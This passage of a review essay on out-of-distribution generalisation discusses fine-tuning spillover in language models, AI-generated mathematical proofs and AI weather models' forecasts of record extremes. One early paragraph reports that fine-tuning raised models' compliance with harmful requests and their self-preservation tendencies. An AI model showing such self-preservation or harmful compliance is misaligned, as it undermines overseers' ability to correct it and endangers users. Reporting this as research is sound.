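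The unintended changes, which Hunter and colleagues call spillover, were typically about a quarter as large as the intended change. The researchers then compared ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| An instruction to the same model to show the tendency | 0.58 |
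| Average spillover from training the other tendencies | 0.58 |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 (best version) | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral text | 0.34 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

The best method works only if someone has already run the same experiment on another model. The third row shows that much of the spillover hardly depends on which tendency the researchers trained. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to move back towards how it was before its developers trained it to be an assistant. Fine-tuning for any purpose may therefore undo some of a model's earlier training.

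Some of the side effects matter for safety. Fine-tuning for cooperation increased all three models' compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on the study's scale. Training them to claim sentience increased self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, which seems right given how rough the best forecasts are.

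Each experiment was run only once. Sample answers written to show one tendency also often contain traces of others, so some of the spillover between tendencies may come from the examples rather than from how the model generalises. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced one odd habit to its source by changing the training data. The model Tülu 3 tended to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part mathematics problems. The habit's frequency varied with the number of fine-tuning examples that contained the phrase, and the habit disappeared when the researchers removed the phrase from the data.

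### Proofs that no training set contained

In mathematics, by contrast, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs in October 2026 that solved problems mathematicians had been unable to solve. One settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

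No training set contained this proof, so a language model can produce correct and important text that goes far beyond its training examples. The proof also limits the argument by Das and Srivastava, which assumed that nothing in the training data separates true new statements from false ones. Mathematical training data contain much that helps separate them, because the rules of valid inference are the same for old and new theorems.

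The Unique Games Conjecture was a familiar input, because researchers had written about it in standard mathematical language for more than twenty years. Only the answer was missing. The text detectors have to classify new text, although both possible answers, "human" and "machine", are familiar. Success with the conjecture is therefore weak evidence about how well a detector will handle new text.

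The contrast isn't complete, because a model that writes a long proof has to continue from its own earlier steps, which are new inputs, and it must have handled many of them correctly. But a valid step remains valid however unusual the proof around it, so the inputs shift without changing what counts as a right answer. In a new hospital or a new kind of essay, however, the clues a model has learned may not mean the same thing.

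Mathematicians can also discard a model's failed attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that the release contained solutions or progress on 372 of them, which is about 9%. That rate is impressive for open problems but would be far too low for a classifier that had to answer every time. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty proof however strange it is, but nobody can run a comparable check on each tissue sample from a new hospital. Wang and colleagues make outside checks of this kind central to their proposal because language models often give fluent wrong answers with no sign that anything is wrong.

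We also don't know whether the proof was out-of-distribution in the strict sense. Human mathematicians might eventually have found the same construction, so it may lie inside the support of P. A more direct test of unfamiliar inputs would be to give a model problems in a newly invented formal system whose rules resemble nothing in published mathematics, and to count every attempt, including the failures.

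## Forecasting weather beyond the historical record

Weather allows a cleaner test of events that are possible but missing from the training sample. The archive shows which weather a model has learned from, and a record-breaking event proves that the atmosphere can produce such weather. Physics-based models also provide a strong alternative for comparison, because they calculate the weather from equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which still hold when a record is broken.

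AI weather models learn from records of past weather. Most use ERA5, which reconstructs past states of the whole atmosphere by combining observations with a physics-based model. A network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step. When accuracy is averaged over all days and places, these models now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts, and they run at least 10,000 times faster. But record-breaking weather is too rare to affect that average much.

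### Cyclones removed from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained an AI weather model called FourCastNet after deliberately removing the strongest tropical cyclones from its training data. Lower air pressure at a cyclone's centre means a stronger storm, so they dropped every snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top of the five-step scale.

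A model trained without strong cyclones might do worse simply because it has less data. To control for this, the researchers made a training set of the same size by removing snapshots at random while keeping all the strong cyclones. Two more training sets left out strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. Together with the full data and the set without any strong cyclones, this made five training sets. The researchers trained five networks on each, from different random starts, for a total of 25 models.

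The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. ERA5 understates the strength of cyclones, so these categories don't match the official ones exactly. Each network made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting conditions.

One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. With the full or control training data, nearly all the forecasts showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Without strong cyclones in the training data, every forecast showed the storm weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

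The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began while a storm was still weak, the model trained without strong cyclones predicted some strengthening for about a day, but this slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980. When the forecast began after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the model predicted that it would weaken. This resembles the drift towards familiar answers that Kang and colleagues found in other networks. The error is dangerous because people in the storm's path would expect only a Category 3 cyclone, and the forecast would give no sign that it was wrong.

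Standard scores did not reveal the problem, because the model trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the other models did. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

The model had also seen pressures below 988 hPa, because the training data still included storms outside the tropics, which often reach such pressures. But those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Wind and pressure are therefore related differently in the two kinds of storm, and seeing these pressures in storms outside the tropics did not help the model with tropical cyclones.

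Training on strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. When the researchers removed these storms from the training data for only one ocean, the model predicted that all the test storms there would strengthen, and it forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data.

Two popular remedies look unpromising. Giving rare events more weight in training can't help when the training data contains none. Building physical laws into the network might not help much either. In a real cyclone, the pressure force roughly balances the forces that come from rotation, but FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance near the storm's centre even when trained on all the data. The model trained without strong cyclones was not noticeably worse in this respect, so the missing balance can't explain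 its failure. Sun and colleagues see more promise in adding strong storms simulated by physics-based models to the training data.

The experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of weather. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, report a more encouraging result with a different kind of system, StormGen, which generates possible continuations of a Texas rainstorm from its first hours. They trained it without the 96 storm periods that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. The generated storms still reached well into the excluded region. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated storms came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall.

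This shows that a generative model can produce storms beyond its training data, but the task was easier than forecasting. StormGen received the storm's early rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, so it did not have to predict whether one was coming. Some of the withheld storms may also have been new only in combining a duration and a peak that had each occurred separately in training.

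### Records set in 2020

Retraining models is expensive, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on naturally occurring weather records. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any more extreme value in 2020 counted as a record.

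This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The numbers are large because, even in a stable climate, each cell would have about a 1 in 40 chance of a new high in any given month after 39 years of data, and warming raises that chance. One heatwave can also break records in many neighbouring cells and at several times, so there were far fewer independent events than records.

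Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast ranges, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. On record-breaking events, HRES did better than all three at almost every range, and the gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days. The same was true in 2018.

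The AI models forecast too few records. They forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and the errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forecasts behave as if softly capped near the most extreme local value in the training data. HRES has no such cap, because its equations apply at any temperature.

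GraphCast did worse than HRES even though the set-up slightly favoured it. Its forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data up to 2019, while the records were based on data up to 2017, so its training data may have included local precedents for some of the "records".

### A perfect mean forecast that never shows a record

In October 2026, two studies objected that these AI models produce a single number when the right answer is a range of possibilities. The models are trained to minimise squared error or a similar loss, and the number with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes.

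Suppose that, given everything we know today, the temperature at a certain place in three days follows a normal distribution with a mean of 39.5 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. The best single forecast is 39.5 °C, which is below the record. But the record is only half a standard deviation above the mean, so the chance of breaking it is 31%. Even a model that had the exact distribution would never forecast a record on such days if it gave only the best single forecast.

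If we look only at the days that set a record, the forecast appears biased. The table shows how this apparent bias changes as we require a larger margin.

| Days included | Share of all such days | Average temperature | Average error of the ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 31% | 40.6 °C | 1.1 °C too low |
| Above 41 °C | 6.7% | 41.4 °C | 1.9 °C too low |
| Above 42 °C | 0.6% | 42.3 °C | 2.8 °C too low |

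The error grows almost linearly with the margin, much like the errors of the AI models, but this forecast has no cap. If conditions were hotter and the mean were 43 °C, the forecast would be 43 °C. Errors that grow with the margin therefore aren't enough to show that a model can't extrapolate. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument in general form.

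However, the argument does not explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulated future, not a mean. If it were a random draw from the same bell curve, it would be too low by the same 1.1 °C on average on record-breaking days, because the draw doesn't depend on how the weather turns out. Its typical (root mean square) error on those days would be larger, at 1.6 °C compared with 1.25 °C for the mean. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about the coming extremes, a tendency to forecast temperatures that are too high, or a target that was easier to predict.

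### Scoring only the events that happened

A tendency to forecast temperatures that are too high would help because the main comparison scored forecasts only on days when a record fell. In the situation above, a forecaster who always announces 41 °C has a typical error of 0.6 °C on record-breaking days, half that of the ideal forecast. Over all days, the error is 1.8 °C, compared with 1.0 °C for the ideal forecast. If we judge forecasts only on the disasters that happened, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

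Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem in several ways. They reported errors over all days, which gave no sign that HRES's forecasts were exaggerated. They also measured what share of the records each model predicted came true, and what share of the actual records it predicted. HRES did better on this test too. Finally, they selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, keeping only those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES still had smaller errors, though over far fewer cases.

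These checks make it unlikely that HRES scored best just because it predicted too many extremes, but the choice of reference data, which represent the actual weather, could still have affected the result. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, the analysis of current conditions from which HRES starts. For the record-breaking events found in ERA5, HRES-fc0 tended to be slightly less extreme, which probably made the events easier for HRES to predict. HRES also scored best when they used HRES-fc0 for all models, but HRES-fc0 comes from the same forecasting system as HRES.

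Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and varied the reference. They selected heat and cold records in ERA5 and examined forecasts two days ahead. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the same forecasts of the same events were scored against HRES-fc0. The temperature result of Zhang and colleagues therefore depends heavily on which reconstruction of the weather is used as the reference. Their wind result is more robust, because HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with every combination of references.

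### The odds of record heat

A fairer test compares the probabilities that physics-based and AI models assign to breaking a record. Weather centres usually obtain these by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Each run is a member of an ensemble, and if 15 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability is 30%. Newer AI models also produce ensembles.

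The standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a record as 1 and no record as 0. Lower scores are better. In the example above, forecasting the true probability of 31% scores 0.21 on average, compared with 0.31 for always forecasting 0% and 0.69 for always forecasting 100%. The true probability scores best only because the score includes the days without a record.

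Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, applied this test to forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. For heat records three days ahead, Google DeepMind's AI model WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score 24% better than that of the European Centre's 50-member physics-based ensemble. WeatherGen, another AI model, scored 21% better than the ensemble.

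Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9–17%. If we take the share of members predicting an event as its probability, all these missed records had a forecast probability of zero, so the log loss would be infinite for both systems. During the European heatwave of July 2022, the physics-based forecasts for London became more confident in the wrong temperature as the day approached. With 36 hours to go, all 50 members predicted a lower temperature than London reached.

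Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records, because we are again selecting cases by outcome. The actual temperature has a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding all 50 members. In our example, nearly all of those cases are records, and records occur 31% of the time, so a perfect ensemble would miss about 6% of records. WeatherNext 2 also has a small built-in advantage because it has 64 members. Both effects are far too small to explain a miss rate of 39–45%.

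Wessel and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, adjusting its average and spread using its errors in 2018 and 2019. This cut the missed records to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. The raw forecasts evidently contained useful information about the heat, but their spread was too narrow, and the temperatures they missed were mostly warmer than predicted. The corrected ensemble forecast too many records, however, and its Brier score improved by only 14%, so the AI models still performed better.

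Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES was hotter than the ensemble's average in more than 80% of the record cases. They attribute its good results on records to the fact that it is a single run, not an average over possible futures. But an ordinary ensemble member would be above the average only about half the time, whatever the weather did later. HRES probably ran hotter for another reason, such as its finer resolution or a better starting estimate of the atmosphere.

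The records in this study are relative to 1979–2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 came from a model trained on data up to 2021. Some of these records may therefore have had local precedents in the model's training data.

The results also depend on the reference dataset. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The results above use HRES-fc0, on which both AI models had trained. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which none of the models had trained directly. The AI models still missed fewer records, 50–52% compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble, but the gap was much smaller than with HRES-fc0.

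### Records broken by a wide margin

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided the problem with training years by counting only values in 2022 that exceeded everything from 1979 to 2021. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one, using ERA5 as the main reference. To test forecasts further beyond the record, they raised the threshold in steps based on how much the yearly extremes vary at each place. Their main score compares the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold with the outcome on every day, so it counts false alarms as well as misses. The table shows how much better the AI ensembles scored on heat.

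| Forecast range | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| 10 days | 2–10% | 26–46% |

The AI models' advantage grows as records are broken by larger margins, although a soft cap would lead us to expect the opposite. But only 28 heat cases in the whole year reached the largest margin, and some neighbouring cases probably belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so much of the AI models' advantage came from raising fewer false alarms.

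This is clearest for WeatherNext 2. About 99% of its improvement at the old record, two days ahead, came from days when no record fell. On the 28 deepest cases, its forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. This comparison has the selection problem again and favours a model that predicts extreme heat too often, so it doesn't show that WeatherNext 2 is the worse forecaster. The growing advantage also doesn't show that AI models predict the most extreme heat well.

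Wessel and colleagues found that the same physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records: about three occurred for every two it forecast. The two studies used different references, grids and thresholds. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that their thresholds come from ERA5, so a model with a slightly different climate may score poorly for that reason alone. When they used HRES-fc0 as the reference, three of the four AI models generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, though most did better than it at thresholds further beyond the record.

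Cold records provide better evidence that AI models can forecast beyond the local record. In the 203 deepest cold cases, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead, and WeatherNext 2's average loss was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. These were real events, colder than anything in WeatherNext 2's training data for the same place and month.

The AI models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble is smaller for wind. ArchesWeatherGen did better than the ensemble at every record depth and forecast range. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast did better at two days but were about 5% worse for the deepest records at ten days. GenCast-mini, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen, was worse throughout. Wind peaks are more local than heat, and the study's grid cells were about 170 km across at the equator, so the results provide little evidence about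 the strongest gusts.

### Better cyclone tracks, but weak winds

AI models forecast one aspect of tropical cyclones well and another badly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. WeatherNext 2 placed more probability near the storm's actual position than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. Google DeepMind says in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that its forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

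But the peak winds in WeatherNext 2's forecasts were still too weak, except at the longest ranges. The physics-based ensemble was closer to the right strength. The AI models may be accurately reproducing errors in ERA5, which is a simpler explanation than the failure that Sun and colleagues found. ERA5 underestimates the winds in cyclones, and the AI models produced storms about as weak as those in ERA5, even after further training on HRES-fc0.

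As in real storms, stronger winds also went with lower pressure in WeatherNext 2's forecasts. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83, compared with −0.88 in HRES-fc0. The model learned this relationship although its training loss scored each variable separately. The benchmark includes only cyclones that formed, so it doesn't measure how often the models predict cyclones that never appear.

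### Rain in Dubai

In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the highest amount in the training data for its region. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, according to a review by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. The researchers who studied the case think the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere, which they call translocation.

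This is plausible because one network learns from the whole globe, and developers usually scale each variable by its global average and spread, not by local values. An amount of rain that is unprecedented in Dubai may therefore be well within the range the network has learned to predict. The FourCastNet experiment supports this explanation, because that model could also partly predict storms that were new to one ocean if it had been trained on similar ones in another.

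Results for other rainfall cases are mixed. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) reports that AI models forecast the right order of magnitude for the heaviest daily rainfall in early August 2025, while the European Centre's physics-based model mostly predicted 50–70 mm near the city. But Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast predicted the location of the July 2021 record rain in Henan, China, better than HRES did but underestimated the amount by more. Both cases are hard to interpret without knowing how similar each storm was to earlier ones elsewhere.

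Predicting a local record is therefore a different test from predicting a globally new event. A temperature of 40°C was a record for London in July 2022 but would be ordinary on a summer afternoon in Seville. An unusual combination of wind, pressure and moisture may be new to a model without breaking any record. All three studies of heat records used local thresholds, so they don't show how many of the records had a close precedent somewhere in the training data.

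### Which claims survive

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded in November 2026 that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models. Their search left out preprints, including the October replies, and nearly all the studies of record-breaking events they found had tested AI models that give a single forecast. Their conclusion is fair for those models but out of date for AI ensembles.

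In most comparisons, including the one against weather stations, ensembles from several AI models give better probabilities for local heat records than the European Centre's raw ensemble. The claim that AI models are generally worse at forecasting record heat therefore no longer holds. The soft cap was inferred from growing errors, but an ideal mean forecast also has growing errors, so they don't establish a cap. For wind, HRES still does better than the older AI models on observed records whichever reference is used, and the newer ensembles have only a partial lead.

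The result of Sun and colleagues also holds. The two replies object to comparing a mean forecast with a different kind of forecast, but FourCastNet gives a single forecast whether or not its training data include strong cyclones. Its forecasts regularly went below 970 hPa when it was trained with those cyclones but stopped near 980 hPa when they were left out, so the difference must come from the missing storms. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly still lists unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models.

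It is not yet known whether newer models share this weakness. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they suggest more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model. Doing this with an AI ensemble would show whether the ensemble gives an unprecedented cyclone a small but useful probability, or almost none. Until then, Zhang and colleagues' advice to keep running physics-based models alongside AI models seems right, especially for storms stronger than any in the global archive.
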